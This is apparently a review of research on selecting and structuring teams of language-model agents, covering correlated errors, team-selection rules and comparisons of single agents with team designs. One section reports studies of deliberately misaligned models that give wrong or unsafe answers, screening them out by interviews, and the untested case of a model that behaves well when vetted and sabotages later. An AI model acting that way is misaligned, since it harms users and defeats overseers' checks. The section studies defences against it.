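A synergy graph separates ability from compatibility. The conversation graph can't, so two weak models that write alike can have as strong a link as two excellent ones. The synergy graph also predicts a score for each team, which gives a rule for choosing one. But it requires many scored results. In one set of simulations, Liemhetcharat and Veloso used 100 observations of every pair and trio, which comes to 16,500 for ten agents. The conversation graph requires no scores, which is its main attraction for a firm that has no way to grade the work.

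### Later work on cooperation

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of Furuya and Kitagawa's experiment and no method that builds directly on it. Two papers from April 2026 study related questions.

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had agents state which groups they would prefer to join. When a prompt led the agents through the comparison step by step, 73.2% of the resulting divisions into groups were stable, meaning that no agent preferred to move, compared with 41.8% under an ordinary prompt. Stability does not measure accuracy, so a stable division can still contain groups that do poor work.

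In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) looked for signs of cooperation by having 41 models play six games from behavioural economics, with ten copies of the same model in each game. The same models then worked in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget.

The most consistent predictor was behavior in a game where players draw on a common pool to improve their own work, and everyone loses if either of two groups falls short. Models that took more from the pool produced worse reports. After controlling for model size and three benchmark scores, Kumar and colleagues found that taking one standard deviation more went with a drop of 2.3 percentage points in accuracy and 23.2 points in completeness.

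Results from other games were mixed. Models that made more effort in a coordination game wrote more accurate but less complete reports. Taking more was associated with much higher quality in one version of a resource-sharing game and much lower quality in the other. These two measures probably overlap so much that neither estimate is very informative by itself.

Such profiles take much less time than conversations between all pairs, because the time grows with the number of models instead of the number of pairs. Playing all six games once took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one scientific report, and about 20 rounds of games were enough for a reliable profile. However, every team in the experiment consisted of copies of one model, so the profiles can help a firm decide which model to build a team from, but not which models to combine.

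## Selecting models from test results and interviews

A majority vote helps most when its members make different mistakes. On yes-or-no questions, a vote among three models that are each 70% accurate is right 78.4% of the time if their errors are independent. If no two of the models ever failed on the same question, the vote would always be right. If exactly two of them failed on 45% of the questions, with each pair failing together on 15%, each model would still be 70% accurate, but the vote would be right only 55% of the time.

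Shared errors are a reason to avoid putting similar models on the same team, but the conversation graph groups them. Two papers from September 2026 test what happens when a firm selects models on evidence of their abilities. One describes C²-MAS, a method that measures shared errors directly. The other, "You're Hired", compares many selection rules, including interviews.

### How often models fail together

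*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often than others, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A firm that picks the most accurate models may therefore also be picking the ones most likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

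Models' choice of wrong answers matters because a vote can succeed even when most models are wrong, if their wrong answers differ. If two of five models are right and the other three pick three different wrong options, the right answer wins. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

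More voters may not help much either. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, give every model a hidden score on each question. Part of the score reflects how hard the question is for all models and part is specific to the model, which errs when its score falls below a threshold. Let α be each model's accuracy and ρ the correlation between any two models' hidden scores. As the number of models grows, the error rate of even the best possible aggregation rule approaches

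Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Among 12 models answering medical questions, the average ρ was 0.55. For models with an accuracy of 70%, this correlation gives a minimum error rate of 24%. An unlimited number of them would therefore be right 76% of the time, less often than three independent ones.

Neither a vote nor a router (a program that picks one model to answer each question) can be right when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of problems, so a perfect router would have scored 94.8%, compared with 83.6% for the best model. Real routers may achieve little of this possible improvement. In a separate test of 15 models on easier questions, a simple router scored 90.6%, the best single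 model scored 90.1%, and three more sophisticated routers did no better than that model.

### Similar models or different ones?

Choosing models for their differences can also go wrong. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors are independent, the best team consists of the most accurate models. Differences matter only because real errors are correlated, and weak models often differ because they make more errors. In the medical test, a rule that penalised overlapping predictions selected GPT-5-chat (83.1% accurate) first, then added Llama 3.1 8B (66.0%) and GPT-4.1 nano (66.8%). The team's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

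Picking the five most accurate models gave an error rate of 17.0%, although four of them came from OpenAI and tended to fail together. Adding models one at a time gave the lowest error rate, 16.3%. The selection rule was based on how much information a model's answers added about the correct answer, given the answers of the models already on the team. It chose strong models from several developers.

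Chen found a similar pattern. Across all 455 possible trios from 15 models, the majority vote scored an average of 10 percentage points below the trio's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones, because weaker members outvoted the strongest. When the members were about equally accurate, three different models beat three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. On mathematics problems, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

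Different models are a good choice when team members answer separately and are about equally accurate. Similar models could be better when members have to build on each other's messages, but Furuya and Kitagawa did not test this. Similarity can also help a firm find specialists, as it did with the mathematics cluster in their study.

The two ideas also use different measures. Models can discuss a topic in similar language and still fail on different questions. A firm could use conversations to find a group that suits the subject, then use test results to choose members that make different mistakes.

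### How C²-MAS scores a team

C²-MAS, which Teng and colleagues describe in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, combines three measurements on a set of development questions with known answers. The first is each model's accuracy. To measure shared failures, it uses Yule's Q, a statistic from 1900 that compares two models through a table like this one, for 100 questions:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
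|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 55 | 15 |
| Model A wrong | 15 | 15 |

Q multiplies the two cells where the models have the same result, multiplies the two where they differ, and divides the difference between the products by their sum:

Q = (55 × 15 − 15 × 15) / (55 × 15 + 15 × 15) = 600 / 1,050 = 0.57

Both models are 70% accurate. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 49 questions out of 100 and both wrong on 9, and Q would be 0. Q is 1 if they always fail together and −1 if they never do.

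C²-MAS averages Q over all pairs in a team, which can hide differences in how often the majority is right. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions, each model fails on two of them, and each pair has exactly one failure in common. If all three fail on question 1 and each also fails alone on one of the other questions, the majority is right on three questions out of four. If instead A and B fail on question 1, A and C on question 2, and B and C on question 3, the majority is right only on question 4. Q is 0 for every pair in both cases. Chen proves a related result, that with three or more models, no statistic about pairs can determine how often all of them fail.

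The third measurement compares the probabilities that models give to the answer options. Two models may both choose option B, one giving it a probability of 90% and the other giving it only slightly more than C. If C is correct, the second model's probabilities can help the team. C²-MAS measures such differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for sets that don't overlap.

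A team's score is

z(accuracy) + 0.13 × z(1 − Q) + 0.05 × z(divergence)

where each term is an average over the team, and z expresses it in standard units relative to the whole pool. Teng and colleagues chose the two weights by trying many values on the development questions. The weights are small: a team that is one unit worse in accuracy needs to be 7.7 units better in its error pattern to make up for it. The diversity terms therefore mostly decide between teams of nearly equal accuracy.

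The search is greedy. It starts with one model, repeatedly adds whichever model raises the score most, and stops when the team is full. It does this from every starting model and keeps the best team it finds. The experiment chose teams of three from 11 models, which allows only 165 possible teams, so a program could easily have scored them all. The greedy search would save time with larger pools.

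### What diversity added to accuracy

The 11 candidates were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the main results, Teng and colleagues trained a small program on the development questions to combine the members' probabilities into one answer. They used seven main benchmarks and six held-out ones, which played no part in measuring how the models differed:

| Selection rule | Seven main benchmarks | Six held-out benchmarks |
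|---|---|---|
| Random teams | 71.94% | 61.12% |
| Best single model, three samples | 71.94% | 64.45% |
| Adding whichever model helps the team most | 74.65% | 66.25% |
| Accuracy only | 74.72% | 66.43% |
| C²-MAS | 75.52% | 66.74% |

Taking diversity into account raised average accuracy on the seven main benchmarks by 0.80 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 1.16. On four of them, C²-MAS chose the same team it would have chosen based on accuracy alone. On each of the other three, it replaced one member, and accuracy rose by an average of 1.87 points. For example, on a common-sense test, it replaced InternLM3, which scored 75.9% alone, with GLM-4, which scored 74.4%, and the team's accuracy rose from 81.7% to 84.2%.

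C²-MAS did not lower accuracy on any of the main benchmarks in this comparison, so Teng and colleagues describe it as a safe addition. On the held-out benchmarks, however, when the team's answer came from multiplying the members' probabilities, C²-MAS averaged 64.62%, slightly below the 64.93% for accuracy alone. The 2004 method in the third row did better than both, at 65.73%. It tests the growing team directly on the development questions instead of inferring its quality from pairs, and these tests take almost no computation when the answers are already stored.

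Choosing accurate members and combining their answers accounts for 2.78 of the 3.58 points gained over a single model on the main benchmarks. All models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Under this rule, even GPT-4o scored only 30% on a set of algebra questions, so the results may not apply to models that are allowed to reason before answering.

### Many ways to hire four models

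C²-MAS covers only teams whose members answer separately. In "You're Hired", Cao and colleagues also test teams whose members revise each other's work or merge into one model. They compare nine selection algorithms with three simple baselines:

| Family | Evidence | Selection rules |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | None, model size or test scores | Random; four largest; four best alone |
| Stated diversity | Developers' descriptions | Differences in descriptions |
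| Observed diversity | Answers to test questions | Differences in writing style, abilities or benchmark scores |
| Hybrids | Descriptions and abilities | Both kinds of difference together; strongest half of the pool first, then differences in descriptions |
| Language-model recruiters | Descriptions or interviews | Choice by prompt; predicted team score; interviews |

The style measure trains a program to identify which model wrote an answer, and counts models as similar if the program often confuses them. The ability measure uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a candidate's abilities from which questions it answers correctly. Cao and colleagues tested two versions of each difference-based rule, one that searches for the most varied team and one that searches for the least varied.

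Each team had four members. One pool contained ten versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned on different data. The other contained 32 models based on a collection that independent developers contributed to *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026).

The larger pool was less varied than its size suggests because, according to an appendix, all 32 candidates were copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained to imitate the contributed models. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* used such copies only for methods that combine models' weights, and used the original models for the rest. The "four largest" baseline also can't show the effect of choosing larger models, because its models were chosen by the size of the originals and the copies were all the same size.

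The teams worked in four ways:

- Routing: a language model reads the members' descriptions and sends each question to one of them.
- Revision: the members criticise and revise a shared draft for three rounds.
- Merging: a program combines the members' weights into a single model.
- Blending: a program ranks the members' answers, and one member writes a final answer based on the best three.

The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MBPP (short Python programs). The three tests and four ways of working make 12 combinations for each pool.

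### No rule won throughout

These are some of the results for the larger pool, in per cent:

| Selection rule | GSM8K, routing | GSM8K, revision | GSM8K, merging | GSM8K, blending | TruthfulQA, blending | MBPP, blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.9 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 46.0 | 55.9 |
| Random | 49.6 | 69.8 | 28.4 | 37.5 | 43.0 | 48.6 |
| Four best alone | 78.9 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 42.3 | 55.9 |
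| Most different descriptions | 21.7 | 87.9 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| Most different abilities | 77.3 | 84.3 | 43.2 | 86.6 | 57.2 | 57.3 |
| Most similar abilities | 66.0 | 82.7 | 87.3 | 84.5 | 35.7 | 47.4 |
| Interviews | 33.9 | 67.3 | 12.3 | 28.2 | 43.9 | 53.0 |

The rule that picked the models with the most different descriptions produced the best team in five of the 12 combinations, more than any other rule. But a team that does well under one method of combining models can do badly under another. The four models this rule picked scored 87.9% on GSM8K when they revised a shared draft and only 16.1% when merged.

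Whether merging worked better with similar or varied models depended on the benchmark. On GSM8K, the team with the most similar abilities scored 87.3% and the most varied team scored 43.2%. On TruthfulQA, the similar team scored 34.8% and the varied team 59.6%. The members' skill at mathematics probably explains the GSM8K result better than how easily they merge.

On GSM8K, the 17 rules other than random selection produced 68 results across the four ways of working, and only 15 beat the best single model. Over all 12 combinations, the best single model averaged 61.6%, and only the rule that picked models with the most different abilities did better, at 61.8%. In the pool of ten, the best single model averaged 57.3% and no rule matched it. The closest rule, which picked models with the most similar benchmark scores, averaged 55.2%.

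Even this comparison may overstate the teams' advantage. With routing, random teams averaged 58.0% on TruthfulQA, while the "best" single model scored 46.0%. A router only chooses which member answers, so random teams are unlikely to beat the pool's best model by 12 points. The single model was probably not the best one for TruthfulQA, and a firm that chose a model specifically for such questions could expect a higher score.

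Cao and colleagues recommend selecting by observed abilities as the safest default. In the larger pool, the results give this some support, because the team with the most different abilities avoided the worst failures and had the highest average. In the pool of ten, however, the same rule averaged 53.0%, lower than several other rules. The evidence is stronger for testing a few candidate teams in the way they will work, with the best single model as a baseline.

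### Misaligned candidates in the pool

A firm that recruits from a public collection may also come across models that deliberately give wrong, misleading or unsafe answers. To study this, Cao and colleagues used six such models that Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) had built for *Among Us*. In that earlier project, adding one such model to a group of five ordinary ones lowered results by an average of 7.12% on reasoning tests and 7.94% on safety tests.

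Cao and colleagues replaced between one and six models in a pool of ten with misaligned ones and repeated the experiment ten times with different replacements. The misaligned models had harmless one-line descriptions like those of the others. With four of them in the pool, a random team of four would include 1.6 on average, and only 15 of the 210 possible teams would have no misaligned models.

Interviews were the most effective way to exclude misaligned models. The rule that first keeps the strongest half of the pool also did better than chance. Selecting by differences in descriptions did about as well as chance, as expected when the descriptions don't reveal the misalignment. Some rules that favor unusual models are especially vulnerable, because a model that deliberately gives wrong answers looks very different from the rest.

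These models were relatively easy to catch because they tend to give bad answers to any question. An interviewer can reject a model for poor answers without knowing whether the cause is malice or incompetence. The experiment did not include a model that answers well in the interview and misbehaves later. Excluding bad candidates beforehand is also a different task from dealing with a saboteur inside a working team.

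### Why good interviews produced weak teams

The interviewer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, asked each candidate four questions. For each question, it picked a new topic from a list of five: reasoning, programming, factual knowledge, honesty about uncertainty, and general conversation. It was instructed to ask questions that expose weaknesses, such as one with a subtly false premise. It then rated the candidate from 1 to 10.

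The first ratings hardly distinguished the candidates, since all ten in the smaller pool received 9 or 9.5. Cao and colleagues therefore had the interviewer compare up to ten anonymous transcripts side by side and describe how they differed before rating the candidates again. The four candidates with the highest ratings became the team.

In the pool of ten, these teams averaged 54.3% over the 12 combinations, compared with 50.0% for random teams. The method that chose them was the best at keeping out misaligned models, but in the pool of 32 its teams averaged 47.8%, compared with 50.5% for random teams.

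Several features of the interviews could explain this. Four answers provide very little evidence about a candidate, whereas the rules based on abilities used 887 development questions per candidate. The interviews also measured general quality, while GSM8K tests mathematics, so a mathematics specialist that converses poorly could easily lose its place to a generalist that converses well. Ranking candidates one by one also does not account for whether they make the same mistakes.

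The interviewer may also have been a poor judge. It was no larger than the candidates and came from the same family. Kim and colleagues found that when one model judges others, it overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. A stronger interviewer with questions about the actual task might do much better, but Cao and colleagues didn't test one.

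A firm may find interviews more useful as a first filter than as the whole selection process. It could use them to remove the worst candidates, then choose among the rest by testing them on questions from its own work.

### Larger pools and new tasks

A larger pool contains more good teams, but also more bad ones. Cao and colleagues drew teams of four from pools of 8, 16, 24 and 32 candidates. Some selection rules did better with 16 candidates than with 8. By 32, several had stopped improving or had become worse, especially with blending. Random teams also did much worse at 32, which suggests that many of the last models added were weak.

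Another experiment kept the pool at 32 models and varied how many were distinct, from four models with eight copies each to 32 different models. Replacing copies with new models helped at first, then made little difference. The rule based on abilities did worse on TruthfulQA with 32 different models than with fewer. Once a pool covers the main skills, selecting for difference may only add models that differ because they perform badly.

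Selection can also fail when the work changes. Cao and colleagues tested three rules on two new kinds of task: recognising requests that a model should refuse, and answering graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. The only rule to beat random teams throughout was the one that predicts a team's score from its members' descriptions:

| Selection rule | Refusals, routing | Refusals, blending | Science, routing | Science, blending |
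|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.3% | 26.1% | 22.4% | 26.9% |
| Most different abilities | 38.6% | 29.7% | 19.2% | 33.3% |
| Most different writing styles | 45.3% | 25.1% | 17.2% | 40.4% |
| Predicted team score | 48.6% | 33.1% | 28.3% | 34.3% |

This is surprising because the predictor was trained only on teams from the smaller pool and had no data on how the new candidates answered questions. But the science results are weak evidence. The test had only 99 questions, and most results have a margin of error of about nine points. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The predictor's teams also did only slightly better than random teams on the main tasks in the larger pool, averaging 53.0% compared with 50.5%.

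Both C²-MAS and "You're Hired" used small models, most of them far behind the best models of late 2026. Cao and colleagues note that larger models may behave more alike, or may gain more from revising each other's work. Chen's results suggest that the basic problem remains with stronger models. Weaker members still made a vote less accurate, and all the models still failed on some of the same questions.

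The tests also had short answers that a program could check, and many were multiple-choice. Multiple-choice questions can make shared failures look rarer than they are, because in a large pool at least one model is likely to guess the right option. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. All the models failed on 10 of the questions without options, but on none with them. A firm that selects a team on multiple-choice questions and then has it write reports may therefore find that the team's members fail on the same tasks more often than the test results suggested.

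## A controlled comparison of single agents and four team structures

The results in "You're Hired" suggest that how a team works can matter as much as who is on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration*, studied how teams work while holding other things as constant as they could. The group, which includes researchers from Google and MIT, released a first version in December 2025 and later enlarged it from 180 to 260 configurations. Each configuration combines one model, one benchmark and one of five designs:

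- Single agent: one agent does all the work.
- Independent: three agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Centralized: an orchestrator divides the work among three agents and combines their results, for up to five rounds.
- Decentralized: three agents read and challenge one another's work for three rounds, then settle on an answer.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also send each other some messages directly.

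The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main experiment, every agent on a team ran on the same model, with the same tools and task prompts as the single agent. The study varies which agents communicate with each other, but doesn't test how to word roles or select members.

### Large gains on one benchmark, large losses on another

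The table gives scores averaged over all models, with the change relative to the single agent in brackets. For example, a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% is 28.2 percentage points, or 80.8% of the original score.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
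| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralized, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

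The average change across the six benchmarks and four team designs is −0.3%, but the results vary enormously. Without the Finance Agent benchmark, the average would be about −15%.

Kim and colleagues explain the two extremes by comparing records of individual runs. On a Finance Agent question about a merger, the single agent searched the news, then company filings, and then followed leads one at a time, but its research was too narrow. In the centralized team, one agent researched news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effect on the company's operations. None had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

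In the PlanCraft example, the task is to craft a diorite wall. The single agent looked up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in two rows of three), moved the blocks into the crafting grid and made the wall. The centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up a recipe takes a moment and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do, and the other two used up tokens on messages.

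The two benchmarks have almost the same rating on the study's scale of task complexity (0.41 for Finance Agent and 0.42 for PlanCraft), so difficulty alone doesn't account for the contrast. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when a task splits into parts that agents can do side by side. The examples fit this explanation well, but it came after the results. The study has no separate measure of how well a task divides, and its complexity ratings partly reflect how badly teams did on each benchmark.

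Other evidence supports the conclusion. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, derived predictions from the theory of many computers working together, and found that gains from larger teams follow classical laws that depend on the structure of the task. A well-known law of this kind is Amdahl's. If a fraction f of a job can be split among n workers, they can finish it at most

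1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

times as fast as one worker. Three workers could do a job that is 90% divisible 2.5 times as fast, but a job that is 30% divisible only 1.25 times as fast. The formula concerns speed rather than accuracy, and it leaves out the time that workers spend talking to each other.

### What the overhead means in tokens

Kim and colleagues report a coordination overhead of 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralized teams, 285% for centralized teams and 515% for hybrid teams. These percentages match the increase in turns (rounds of reasoning and response) over a single agent. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, and a centralized team averaged 27.7.

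To turn this into tokens, suppose a single agent uses 4,800 reasoning tokens on a task, the average budget in the study. That is about 667 tokens per turn. A team that thinks as long on each turn uses far more in total, and a team with the same total has far less for each turn:

| Design | Turns | Tokens per task, at 667 per turn | Tokens per turn, with 4,800 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 4,800 | 667 |
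| Independent | 11.4 | 7,600 | 421 |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 17,400 | 184 |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 18,500 | 173 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 29,500 | 108 |

It isn't clear which column is closer to what happened. Kim and colleagues state that all designs had the same average budget of reasoning tokens. But they also report that the single agent and the centralized team had nearly the same average success rate, and that the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token. This implies that the centralized team used about three times as many tokens. The step limits also differed. A single agent could take at most 10 steps per task, while three workers taking three steps each in up to five rounds could take 45.

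*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) also notes that the study does not describe enforcing a token limit during runs. Part of the 80.8% gain on Finance Agent may therefore come from extra reading, which a single agent with more steps could also have done. The losses on PlanCraft are harder to explain this way, because the teams did worse despite any extra tokens they were allowed.

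### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known result is the rule of thumb that a team is likely to help if a single agent solves fewer than about 45% of the tasks, and likely to hurt if it solves more. When a single agent is already strong, a team has less to improve but still has the overhead of working together.

The threshold comes from a regression, a formula fitted to the scores of all 260 configurations. In simplified form, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

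0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single-agent score, measured in standard deviations from its average. The effect is zero when P is 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, slightly above the average, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%.

Both coefficients are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second were known exactly, this would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) once the calculation accounts for all the results coming from only six benchmarks. The preprint cites a different coefficient, which does remain significant, as confirmation of the rule. However, that coefficient shows only that models tend to do well in teams on the benchmarks where they do well alone, which would be true whether or not teams stop helping.

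Kim and colleagues also checked the rule on the two coding benchmarks. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it correctly predicted whether a team would beat the single agent. Each score came from only 20 tasks, so one task is worth five points and the margin of error is about 20 points.

The check also compared the single agent with whichever of the four teams did best. If all five designs were equally good, one of the teams would come first by luck about four times out of five. This makes the predicted gains below 45% easy to find and the predicted losses above it more convincing. A firm, however, has to choose its design before seeing the results. If it had chosen the centralized team each time, it would have gained in five of the nine combinations below the threshold, tied in two and lost in two. At or above the threshold, it would have lost in all seven.

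Yang and Shi also point out that an unlucky run lowers a single agent's score, which both moves the agent towards the "weak" side of the threshold and makes the team look better by comparison. If a share λ of the variation in single-agent scores reflects real differences and the rest is luck, a graph of the team's gain against those scores will have a slope of −(1 − λ), even when real ability has no effect on the gain. With λ = 0.8, the gain would appear to shrink by two points for every ten-point rise in single-agent score. Their remedy is to measure each model's ability on different tasks from those used to measure the gain.

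### Predicting the best design

According to Kim and colleagues, the regression picks the best of the five designs for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a version that uses only the model's ability. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research blog about the earlier version of the paper, describe the 87% as success on "unseen tasks". This description is too generous, because the held-out configurations come from benchmarks that were also used to fit the regression, with other models or designs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the regression has trouble predicting scores on a benchmark left out entirely.

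It was also wrong about the best design for three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but a centralized or decentralized team was best in each case. The best team outscored the single agent with all three models, by 48% to 45% with GPT-5.2, 50% to 36% with Gemini 3 Pro and 48% to 34% with Gemini 3 Flash.

The regression has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in scores it wasn't fitted to. A simpler version that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The 16 extra parameters in the full version, including all the measures of coordination, barely improve the predictions.

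One of those measures is error amplification, which is 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. It is an estimate, taken from the records of runs, of how much extra work errors cause, so 17.2 doesn't mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. Measured by final results, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Error amplification is not a significant predictor in the regression (p = 0.66). The study assigns each design a single value for all benchmarks, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of spreading errors from other differences between the five designs.

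An orchestrator that checks its workers may still prevent mistakes. Centralized teams left out needed information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. But fewer omissions didn't lead to better results on most benchmarks.

### A test on customer service

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on customer service, which the original study didn't cover. An agent helped a simulated customer of an airline, shop or telecoms company while following a written policy. The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and a policy advisor. Each team ran on one model and could write about four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation. They published their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations.

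Thirteen combinations of model and company type passed the basic technical checks. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of them and tied in one. In the main analysis, which covers 12 of the 13 combinations, the team did worse by an average of 28 percentage points.

The single agent scored clearly below 45% in two combinations, both in telecoms. The rule predicts that a team will do better in these cases, but the team scored 13 points lower than the single agent with GPT-5 nano and 22 points lower with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Without a token limit, the Gemini team matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, and the GPT team still scored 10 points lower. The rule was right in all ten combinations where the single agent scored clearly above 45%, but so was the simpler rule of always using a single agent.

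Most of the average loss came from overhead, with 74% of it from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. Because a customer supplies information bit by bit, an orchestrator can't divide the task at the start and has to plan again after each message.

However, the team had a serious flaw, because its orchestrator wasn't given the descriptions of the database agent's tools. The orchestrator's orders often named tools that didn't exist or labelled details in ways the tools didn't accept. Only 25% of its orders to change a record worked exactly as written. Giving it the descriptions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with this fix.

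The comparison included a single agent that followed the same planning and reviewing steps as the team, with the same token limit. In telecoms with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it scored 36%, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. The extra steps therefore did no harm when one agent carried them out. The team's lower score came either from dividing the steps among three agents or from hiding the tools from the orchestrator.

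The team's only clear gain came when Yang and Shi changed the model that played the customer. With GPT-5 nano on airline requests, where the single agent scored near 45%, the team went from a tie to a 10-point lead. The result is evidence against using the threshold as a general rule, but tests of one flawed team can't show that orchestrators never help in customer service.

### Sharing work and sharing discoveries

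Even with newer models, it remains unclear whether teams are better than single agents. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building software, both alone and in teams where a lead agent could create helpers. The teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as the single agents. The difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, for Sol at medium reasoning effort. Vals AI suggests weighing a team against letting one agent reason for longer.

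*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (January 2026) treats that choice mathematically. The paper assumes that an agent's advantage over guessing grows roughly as a power β of the computing it receives. Suppose n agents share a budget B equally, answer a yes-or-no question and take a vote. If their errors are independent and each agent's advantage is small, the strength of the vote is proportional to

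√n × (B/n)^β = B^β × n^(1/2 − β)

In that case, more agents help if β is below 1/2, and one stronger agent is better if β is above 1/2. Correlated errors make voting less effective, which further favors the single agent.

A single agent with skills can also replace some teams without extra reasoning. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) turns the team members' specialities into a library of skills for one agent. This agent nearly matches the team's performance with far fewer tokens. It starts to choose the wrong skills once the library passes a certain size, especially if some skills are easy to confuse. Grouping the skills into categories reduces these errors.

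Dividing one piece of work seems particularly hard for agents. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that each represented a different user but shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. A single agent serving all the users got better results than the separate agents in all four settings. Appointing a team leader and clearly stating priorities helped when the agents shared a budget.

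Teams look much better when every agent attempts the whole problem and shares its discoveries. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents shared their findings in a folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a communicating team solved as many tasks as a group of separate agents four times its size. In a contest to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with high accuracy, four communicating copies of GPT-5.6 Sol produced a 1,957-byte program. The best program from four separate copies was 3,160 bytes, and the best human entry was 2,461 bytes.

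These tasks were long and difficult, with a clear measure of progress, so an agent could tell whether another agent's idea was worth adopting. Park and colleagues note that separate agents may do better when computing is limited or progress is hard to judge. Their result is also consistent with that of Kim and colleagues, whose independent teams never exchanged findings and were the worst team design on five of the six benchmarks.

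### Building a team within a budget

Kim and colleagues compare fixed designs. *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses both the models and the way they work together, given a spending limit.

It first ranks the available models by their position on a public leaderboard and estimates what one call to each would cost. It then looks for the affordable combination with the highest total weight. The weights ensure that one better model always counts for more than any number of worse ones within the budget. For model i, the weight is

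Wᵢ = 1 + Σ Wⱼ × ⌊B/cⱼ⌋

where the sum covers all lower-ranked models j, cⱼ is the cost of a call, and ⌊B/cⱼ⌋ is how many calls the budget B would buy. Suppose each call reads and writes 500 tokens. At the paper's prices, a call costs 685 millionths of a dollar for DeepSeek-V3 and 250 for the weaker GPT-4.1 nano. With a budget of 1,250 millionths, the weights are 1 for nano and 1 + 5 = 6 for DeepSeek. The best affordable team is one DeepSeek and two nanos, with a weight of 8.

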